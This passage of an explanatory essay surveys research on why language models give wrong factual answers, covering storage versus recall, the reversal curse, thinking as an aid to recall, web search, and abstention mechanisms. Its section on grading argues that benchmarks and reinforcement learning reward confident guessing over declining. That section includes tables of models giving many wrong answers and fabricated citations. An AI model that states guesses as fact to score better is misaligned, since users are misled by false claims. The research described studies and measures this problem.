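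Over-generalisation is probably the more common problem for ordinary factual questions. Intrusion happens only when a question closely resembles a heavily repeated text, and most questions about obscure people and places don't. But these experiments don't measure how often each error occurs in everyday use, and many wrong answers could have either cause.

Feldman's definition of memorisation suggests a way to tell them apart. He compares a learner trained on a dataset S with one trained on the same data without example i:

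$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid S] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid S \text{ without } i]$$

If the difference is large, the learner got the answer from that example rather than from a general rule. The same comparison would work for wrong answers. Researchers could delete every copy of the cowboy riddle from a training text, keep all the other riddles, and train a second model. If only the first model gets the altered version wrong, stored text caused the error. If the second model also answers as if there were a trick, a general rule is enough to cause the error.

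A cheaper experiment could use invented people. One training text would repeat 1,000 times a single sentence saying that a man named Petkov was born in the Russian city of Kazan. A second would mention 1,000 different Petkovs once each, all born in Kazan. Both would also state a few times that another Petkov, Ivan, was born in Sofia. If the model trained on the first text more often gives Kazan as Ivan's birthplace, repetition does more harm than the general pattern. If the model trained on the second does so more often, the pattern does more harm. Wang and colleagues found the surname effect in models with only 100 million parameters, so small models should be enough for a first test.

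## Is the fact missing, or stored and not recalled?

Most benchmarks only mark answers right or wrong, so when a model gives the wrong birthplace for an obscure footballer, they don't show whether it never learned the right one or failed to recall it.

Researchers who studied rare facts mostly attributed such errors to gaps in knowledge, since accuracy rose with the number of training pages that mentioned a fact. Others now argue that in the largest models many of these errors are failures of recall. If so, better post-training, or letting a model produce some text before it answers, would help more than adding training text.

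### Separate tests for storage and recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to distinguish missing facts from facts that are stored but not recalled. They used only models' answers, because companies keep the weights of most leading models private. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write ten questions about each. They then tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on the resulting benchmark, WikiProfile.

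One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Six of its ten questions test storage and recall:

| Test | What the model sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The start of the Wikipedia article, ending just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same text, then a question about the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
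| Direct question, in two wordings | Only a question about who the bassist was | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question, in two wordings | Only a question about which band Paterson formed | Love and Money |

The other four are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse questions.

Each model answered every question eight times. Its score on a question, g, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out answers that were only partly right or that declined. A fact counts as encoded if the model scores above one half on either of the two tests that include the article. It counts as known only if the model scores above one half on all four questions without the article:

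$$\text{encoded: } \max(g_1, g_2) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \min(g_3, g_4, g_5, g_6) > 0.5$$

The models took the storage tests without "thinking" (producing intermediate text before the final answer), so that they had less opportunity to work out a fact they had not stored. They took the recall tests both with and without thinking.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the leading models at the start of 2026, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Such models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, and still failed on 11 to 12% with thinking. Recall failures made up more than 70% of the errors of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model.

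Model size mainly affected how many facts were stored. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. Recall failures became more common over the same range, reaching 40% of facts when the models answered without thinking, partly because a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored.

The same pattern held for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Calderon and colleagues conclude that leading models store most rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

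### How far the Wikipedia result extends

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, which count a fact as stored if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as recalled only if it passes all four others. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six questions, independently of the rest. It would pass at least one of the two on 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) and all four on only 66% (0.9⁴). We would then record recall failures on a third of the facts, although the model did equally well with and without the article. Results on the same fact are closely related, so the true effect is smaller, but it still widens the gap.

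The models do better when the direct questions are scored separately. GPT-5 passed both direct questions, which run in the same direction as the article, on 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. For the larger models, 40 to 50% of the facts counted as unknown were counted that way only because of the reverse questions. A "recall failure" in this study is therefore often a fact that the model can state when asked the other way round.

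A more serious worry is that the article may let a model infer a fact it never learned. The text before the missing word has a median length of 100 words, and if it places a singer in Lisbon three times, Lisbon is a good guess for the singer's birthplace. Calderon and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to select only facts that a reader could not easily guess, and they switched off thinking in this test. The smallest Gemma model also failed on 85% of the facts, so the articles alone don't make the answers obvious. But a larger model also guesses better. I would want to see the same test on articles about events after each model's cutoff, or about invented bands. The share of those facts that a model completed would be a fair estimate of how much of the 95 to 98% is guessing.

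Calderon and colleagues say their findings, which are based on Wikipedia, may not hold for other text. Training collections often contain several copies of a Wikipedia article, so even the subjects of the least-viewed fifth of pages are probably better covered than most people named in a local newspaper, who have no page.

Two earlier results suggest that recall failures don't explain every factual error. Kandpal and colleagues made a model fail on questions by deleting the relevant documents from its training data, so recall was not the cause. Li found that newer models did no better on obscure questions than older ones of the same size. If most of those errors were recall failures, I would expect several years of better post-training to have fixed some of them. Recall is probably now the main problem for facts of the kind Wikipedia covers, but many more obscure facts are probably missing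 from the models.

### Questions in reverse

A model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Berglund and colleagues named this the "reversal curse" in a 2023 paper. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A.

The way models train helps explain this. Training on a sentence that starts with Oasis and ends with the Boardwalk makes "Boardwalk" more likely after "Oasis", but nothing in the loss for that sentence makes "Oasis" more likely after "Boardwalk". A person who reads the sentence learns the connection in both directions, while a model may need another sentence that names the Boardwalk first.

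Calderon and colleagues dispute the usual interpretation that the model has learned only one direction of the fact. They infer that the models have stored a link that works both ways, and that only producing the answer is harder in reverse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, but the disadvantage disappeared when it had four options to choose from. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were easier for nine of the 13 models, and there was little difference for the other four.

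I'm not sure multiple choice can show that a model has stored the fact. A model that has only learned that "Bobby Paterson" and "Love and Money" tend to appear together could pick the right band from a list. Some lists also contain options that are easy to rule out. One of the three wrong options in the reverse question about Paterson is Friends Again, which the other musicians had already left, according to the question. The models clearly have some information that their open answers don't show, but it could be much vaguer than the fact.

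### Why varied wording makes facts retrievable

Experiments with invented people help explain how a model can store a fact but be unable to use it. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of such people. They then taught each model to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. When each person had one biography, the model could recite the biographies but answered few of the test questions correctly. When each person had several biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, it answered most of them correctly.

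Suppose a person's biography always gives the birthday, then the city, then the university. The model can learn to predict the university from the text before it, including the birthday and city, without ever linking it to the name. A question about where the person studied would typically give the name but not those other details. If the order changes from one biography to the next, the name is the only detail that reliably comes before the university, so the model is more likely to learn the link it needs to answer the question.

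WikiProfile's results look similar. A model given the article sees the text that surrounded the fact in training, rather than only the name. Rare facts appear in fewer wordings across the web than popular ones, so we would expect recall of rare facts to drop most without the article, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro.

Varying the wording of the question had no such effect. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that followed Wikipedia's wording with more conversational ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. The variety of wording in the training data seems to be what matters. A fairly easy remedy may therefore be to rewrite rare documents in several ways, or turn them into questions and answers, before training on them.

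### Thinking as an aid to recall

Thinking can help a model recall a fact such as where Oasis first played, even though, unlike a sum, the question has no steps to work through. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues classed as encoded but not directly known, but at most about 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded. This difference is good evidence that the storage test measures something real, although facts that fail it are probably harder in every way.

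Thinking improved recall most on the kinds of questions where recall was worst. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the reason. They used three models that can run with thinking on or off, so the weights were the same in both conditions, and asked each question up to 100 times. Their main measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each answer has a probability p of being right, this is

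$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

so a model with only a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of getting there in 100 attempts. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

A high pass@100 can also come from luck. If a question asks for a year and 50 years are plausible, random guessing would find the right one at least once in 100 attempts about 87% of the time. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect, however, because thinking also raised the accuracy of single answers. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the models trained to think also became more consistently right, whereas more varied guessing would make them less consistent.

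The experiments point to two mechanisms, and one of them has nothing to do with what the intermediate text says. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler phrase | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

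Each extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers, and for single answers this seems to account for most of the benefit. A single copy of the phrase helped less than the full-length filler, so the gain doesn't come just from switching to thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then became less useful.

The other mechanism is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. With thinking switched off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking on such questions, removed any statement that gave the answer, and showed the rest to the model with thinking switched off. The model then answered correctly, but when given filler of the same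 length instead, it named the seventh king. Across all the questions, these short lists of facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@k from thinking.

Since the model produces these facts itself, some are false. The team checked them using Gemini with web search. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every intermediate fact was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of the difference arises because hard questions produce both false intermediate facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the team compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

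Models may not be using reasoning to recall facts as well as they could. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that reasoning models answer trivia better when the prompt tells them to think step by step, an instruction the models don't need for mathematics. They also found that reinforcement learning on factual questions improves recall. These results make sense because developers have mostly trained these models to reason about mathematics and code, where useful intermediate text is quite different from text that helps recall a fact, such as a list of Nepalese kings.

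Reasoning before answering helps less when a model isn't asked a specific question. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models to list everything they knew about each of 500 subjects, then compared the lists with facts from Wikipedia and other web pages. No model produced more than 35% of the reference facts. More reasoning effort clearly helped only one of the three models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, whose coverage rose from 17.2% to 30.6%. Even that model may not have recalled more, since much of the change was in how readily it answered. It returned an empty list for 90 subjects at low effort and for 15 at high effort.

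The 35% is a poor measure of what the models have stored, because the prompt encouraged short lists. It suggested that a list for a less popular subject might contain only five or ten facts, but the reference lists averaged about 110 per subject. GPT-5.4's coverage rose from 20.7% to 27.4% when the prompt suggested longer lists.

### Correct answers inside the model

Another way to look for unrecalled facts is to search a model's hidden states for the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) did this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* with small open models and questions from PopQA. They took the hidden states from the middle layers and applied the model's own last step, which turns a hidden state into a score for every token. They counted an answer as readable if its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type,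 such as other cities.

For the eight main models, one method could read the right answer in 23 to 42% of errors. A probe trained to find it succeeded in 27 to 31%, and a control probe trained on random labels in 10 to 15%, close to the one in nine expected by chance. The probe's margin over the control is clear but modest. The first method, the probe and a third method all agreed on only 10 to 16% of errors.

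Most errors by these models showed no readable sign of the right answer, which fits the view that small models mostly lack the fact. This isn't proof, because a fact could be stored in a form these methods can't read.

Whether the model then outputs the right answer depends on the difference between two scores at the last layer:

$$M = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{rival}}$$

Here z_answer is the score of the right answer's first token, and z_rival is the score of its strongest competitor. If M is negative, the model starts a wrong answer. Ruscio and Thompson changed the last hidden state so that it supported the right answer as strongly as it typically does when the model answers correctly. This corrected the first token in 83 to 92% of errors, while random changes of the same size did so in less than 1%.

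It would be a mistake to conclude that the models had stored 83 to 92% of the missing facts. The researchers had to know the right answer to make the change, and the change worked no better when the answer had been readable. Only 31 to 38% of the full answers came out right, since the first token of a name still leaves the rest to get wrong. (These figures come from a revised version of the paper, which corrects an error that had distorted several earlier numbers and one conclusion.)

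The study's best evidence for failed recall comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and incorrectly in another. Copying the hidden state from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the network, produced the right first token in 56 to 89% of cases. A hidden state from a different question did so in at most 12%. The model had certainly stored these facts, and changing the prompt format was enough to prevent recall. But the search found only 18 to 45 such prompt pairs per model, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens.

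### Do documents remove the errors?

If a model can search the web, whether its weights lack a fact or fail to produce it makes little difference for short questions with a single answer, because the right page would help in both cases. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that a thinking version of GPT-5 with web search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, a test whose answer key is wrong about 3% of the time.

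Browsing also improves longer answers on familiar subjects. In OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, which covers three tests of long answers, the highest error rate is 37.7%. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, it is 5.7%, although that chart leaves out two of the models.

HalluHard is designed to be a harder test, with 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each one, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge then searches for the source, reads it in full where possible, and counts the claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge instead counts answers that use packages or functions that don't exist.

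Fan and colleagues tested two leading models of the time with and without search:

| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

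Search cut the average share of unsupported claims by about a third for one model and by half for the other, but even the lower rate was roughly three claims in ten. With search, however, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming.

These hallucination rates include true claims with the wrong citation, so they are not rates of factual error. A model without search has to cite from memory, which is hard even when it has the facts right. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, it agreed with human readers 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim.

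Search changed the type of failure more than the totals show. On research questions, it reduced the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. With search, the models usually cited a real paper but often got its contents wrong. The source did not support what the model had written in 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Claude's. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which may explain part of the difference between them.

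Google's FACTS tests show a similar limit. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on questions it had to answer from memory and 73.2% on a test with search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The two tests use different questions, so the scores don't directly measure how much search helps, but search seems to make up for much of the difference in what the two models can recall. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 62 to 70% on another test, which measures faithfulness to a document the user supplies and where neither memory nor search should matter.

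A system also has to search at the right moment, which is difficult when the model has only half learned a fact. In a separate test without search, Fan and colleagues asked models about real but little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and gave more false answers when it was real. Fan and colleagues suspect that a real item leaves enough trace in the training text to prompt an answer, but not enough to make it correct. A system that searches only when the model declines to answer would not look up such a partly stored fact.

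## Why models state errors with confidence

A gap in the training text explains why DeepSeek-V3 could not give Kalai's birthday correctly, but not why it gave three dates when told to answer only if it knew. Theorem 2 covers base models, but developers use post-training partly to stop such guesses.

Newer chatbots still produce these guesses. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three of them what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund whose initials don't match, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included a question about where the user had seen the letters.

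### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of a date can expect 0.3 points if it answers and 0 if it declines. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

They prove that declining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. At least one possible answer must have some chance of being right, so giving it has an expected score above zero, while declining always scores zero.

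The same grading rewards false precision. Someone who half remembers a birthday might honestly reply "sometime in the autumn", but only a specific date such as 30 September can earn the point.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of them, SWE-bench, tests models on fixing software bugs and gives a bad fix the same score as an admission that the model found none. The exception is WildBench, where another language model rates replies to real user messages from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors, but only 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, so even there "I don't know" could score lower than a hallucination. Several of the ten benchmarks test mathematics, coding or following instructions, so the count is evidence about how developers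 grade models in general, not about factual questions in particular.

Test scores affect a model's behaviour because developers use them to choose training methods and model versions. Reinforcement learning can affect it more directly. If a program rewards only answers that match a key, a lucky guess sometimes earns the reward and "I don't know" never does. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduces a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses and argues that the usual grading reinforces overconfidence during post-training.

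Two OpenAI models show how accuracy can favour the worse guesser. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA without telling them how they would mark the answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini is better than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told the models to make their best guess because only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. The share of questions it attempted rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only about 6. Most users would probably have preferred it to decline the additional questions it got wrong.

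The argument about incentives is convincing, but we can't tell from it how much of the overconfidence comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would be to post-train the same base model twice, once with a penalty for errors and once without. GPT-5-mini is also newer than o4-mini and declines far more often, even though most benchmarks still rewarded guessing when OpenAI trained it, so developers can evidently resist the incentive when they want to.

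### Penalties and confidence targets

Exam boards have long discouraged guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did and some Indian entrance exams still do. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models, with the rule stated in the question. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than a fraction t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

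$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the penalty makes it worth answering only above the stated confidence. For a model that is 30% sure, the sums are:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Answer |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | Decline |
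| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | Decline |

The September 2025 version of the paper lists the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, which the 2026 version uses.

Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on how much harm an error would do. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a wrong weight limit for a lift could kill someone. A model that isn't told the penalty for errors has to use the same level of caution for every question. If it is told the penalty, the same model can do well at every threshold by guessing when errors carry no penalty and declining to answer when the penalty is high.

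Kalai and colleagues want developers to add these rules to the benchmarks they already use. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have less effect, because a model that does well on it by declining to answer will lose points on all the others. Letting a model search doesn't remove the problem either, because guessing still scores better on average than declining when the search finds nothing useful.

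The 2026 version tests the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign of strong overconfidence. The result may also explain why asking DeepSeek-V3 to answer "if you know" had so little effect.

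A model could answer every question and state how sure it is. This helps only if the stated confidence is accurate and the reader pays attention to it. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of expert-level questions, most models had calibration errors above 70% in mid-2025. Good calibration would not be enough on its own, because a model that answered every question wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

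In ordinary use, people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be, so the developer has to choose a default. The mathematics doesn't determine what that default should be.

### Whether the errors are inevitable

Kalai and colleagues claim that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. The minimum error rate they derive applies only to a model that stays calibrated to its training text, which rarely follows the words "was born on" with an admission of ignorance.

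Post-training can move nearly all the probability of the wrong dates to "I don't know". The model is then badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it declines to answer far more often than its training text would predict. Its estimates of whether each answer is correct can still be accurate. For example, with no information about a person's birthday, it can correctly give each possible date a probability of 1 in 365 and then decline to name one.

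In a summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model need not be large to avoid hallucinating. A model that has learned nothing about Bulgarian football can safely decline every question about it, while one that has learned a little must estimate which of its answers are reliable.

I think it is correct that these errors are "not inevitable", but this is a weak claim, because a program that declines every question would avoid them. A useful assistant has to answer the questions it can and decline the others, which requires some internal signal of which ones it can answer.

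### How a familiar name leads to an answer

Developers use examples to train models to decline questions. In a simple version of this abstention training, they ask a model many questions with known answers, find those it keeps getting wrong, and train it to reply "I don't know" to them. Google used data of this general kind for Gemma 2, an open model released in 2024, and reported that this improved factual accuracy. But the examples cover only a tiny fraction of what people will ask. The model can decline the right new questions only if something in its hidden states distinguishes questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

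Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a signal of this kind. They asked two sizes of Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of components, each of which often corresponds to a recognisable idea. For each component they calculated

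$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where the two terms are the shares of known and unknown names on which the component was active. A component that responded to every known name and no unknown ones would score 1.

In the middle layers, one component responded mostly to known names and another mostly to unknown ones, across all four types of name. For example, the film title "12 Angry Men" activated the first, and the invented title "20 Angry Men" activated the second. The unknown-name component was also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff.

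To test whether the model uses these signals, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened or removed them while it answered questions. When they strengthened the unknown-name signal in the smaller Gemma model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as one about a well-known basketball player. When they removed the signal, it declined much less often. Strengthening the known-name signal made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss, but on average it reduced declining only slightly.

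The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The changes show that these signals can control whether a model declines. But the changes were about twice the size of the hidden state itself, so they are weaker evidence about how much the signals matter in normal use.

The researchers found the components in the base model, before it had any training as an assistant. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal for unfamiliar names to declining to answer. The signal also reduced how much later parts of the network drew on the name, which they do as a step in recalling facts about it.

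Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, has a similar mechanism, in which declining seems to be the default. It completes the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", but when a user asks which sport Batkin plays, it apologises and declines to answer. Features that favour declining become active whenever a user asks something. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses these features, but an unfamiliar one such as Batkin's does not. Artificially activating the features for familiar names makes the model name a sport for Batkin, sometimes chess.

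This mechanism helps explain some confident errors. The same model declines to name a paper by a less famous researcher, but when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it names a famous paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name is familiar enough to weaken the model's default of declining, even though the model has not produced the title of a paper he wrote. Suppressing the familiarity features strongly enough makes the model decline the Karpathy question too.

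Familiarity with a name is thus a shortcut, like the grass behind a cow. A model that recognizes a name usually knows the answer too, but it may recognize the name without knowing about the paper, date or prize in question. This mechanism also fits Fan and colleagues' finding that models gave more false answers about obscure real works than about invented ones.

It is probably only part of the explanation. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude 3.5 Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, and most of the changes had to be far stronger than any that occur naturally.

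### Accuracy and abstention in current models

If a model's knowledge and its readiness to decline depend on different mechanisms, we would expect some models to be good at one and bad at the other. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from a company that compares AI models, measures the two separately. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate leaves the correct answers out:

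$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 40 questions it did not answer correctly, or 25%, although it got only 10% of all the questions wrong. A third measure, the net score, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each error.

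In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with 79% of questions answered correctly, and gave it the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the 21% it failed to answer correctly that it answered wrongly, was therefore about 57% (51 to 63%, allowing for rounding). Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rates, at about 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters and must store far fewer facts than Claude Fable 5.2, but it was much less likely to give a wrong answer when it lacked the right one.

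Earlier results showed the same split. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the lowest hallucination rate, at under 30%. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis reported the highest accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (57%) and the lowest hallucination rate for Grok 4.20 (17%). The question set changed in October 2026, so the latest figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones. Even so, hallucination rates of 4% suggest that developers have become much better at training models to decline to answer.

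Hallucination rates are easy to misread when they measure wrong answers as a share of only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes such a figure as how often the model hallucinates on factual questions. Voss also reports that the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it answered at most about 2.3% of all questions wrongly. The website Live in the Future gives GPT-5.5 a hallucination rate of 86% and an accuracy of 57%. The model therefore answered 86% of the remaining 43% wrongly, which is 37% of all questions, or about 0.65 wrong answers for each right one. The website instead concludes that there were about 1.5, because it divides 86% by 57%.

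A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model's answers trustworthy. Suppose a small model answers 5% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 8%, meaning that it gives wrong answers to 8% of the other 95%. It then gives wrong answers to 7.6% of all the questions, so most of its answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has a much higher hallucination rate, but only about 13% of the answers it attempted were wrong.

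Which model is better depends on the cost of an error. Here is how Claude Fable 5.2 would compare with an invented model that gets 50% right and 2% wrong, and so has a hallucination rate of 4%:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 (79% right, about 12% wrong) | Invented model (50% right, 2% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 50 |
| 1 | 67 | 48 |
| 3 | 43 | 44 |
| 9 | −29 | 32 |

With a penalty of 1, the more knowledgeable model scores clearly higher. With a penalty of 3, the two models score about the same, and with a penalty of 9, the cautious model scores far higher. Claude Fable 5.2 might decline to answer more often if the prompt stated the penalty.

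The hallucination rate depends on which questions a model fails, as well as on how well it recognises its limits. A small model fails on many names it has never encountered, and those questions should be fairly easy to decline. A very large model's failures probably include more questions about subjects it has partly learned, where a familiar name can mislead it. A fairer comparison would use only questions that both models fail.

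The answer key for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* may also contain mistakes, because a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Training on leaked questions seems less of a concern. The company published only a tenth of the original set, and when it launched the new version, 86 models averaged almost the same net score on public and private questions.

### Wrong answers without a sign of doubt

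Penalties and abstention training can remove an error only if the model has some internal signal that the answer is doubtful. Suppose a model is 95% sure of each of its answers to 1,000 questions, and 950 of them are right. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 9, answering every question still earns 950 − 450 = 500 points, while declining them all earns nothing. Even a perfectly calibrated model should therefore answer them all, and it will make 50 false statements in the same tone as the 950 true ones. Misleading surnames and outdated facts can both cause such errors.

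Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of doubt in a small Gemma chat model when it answered questions rather than declining. The best component they found also responded to ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. It tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones (AUROC 0.732), but in about a quarter of comparisons between a wrong answer and a right one, it was more active before the right answer. By this measure, many wrong answers looked no less certain than correct ones, though other methods may detect more doubt.

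The model was also poor at reporting uncertainty when asked. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. It leaned towards "yes" even for names it had no information about.

An experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many errors survive a check for doubt in larger models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then compared its own two answers. If they were consistent it gave the first, and otherwise it declined. Subtracting the published scores from one another gives the share of wrong answers:

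| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors made by the first three models, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. This supports the argument about incentives. Most of the errors the check missed were ones the model made twice.

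Some of those repeated answers were probably due to chance. A model that gives a particular wrong answer half the time will give it twice in a row a quarter of the time, and a third or fourth attempt would probably produce a different answer. The table therefore overstates how many errors came with no sign of doubt.

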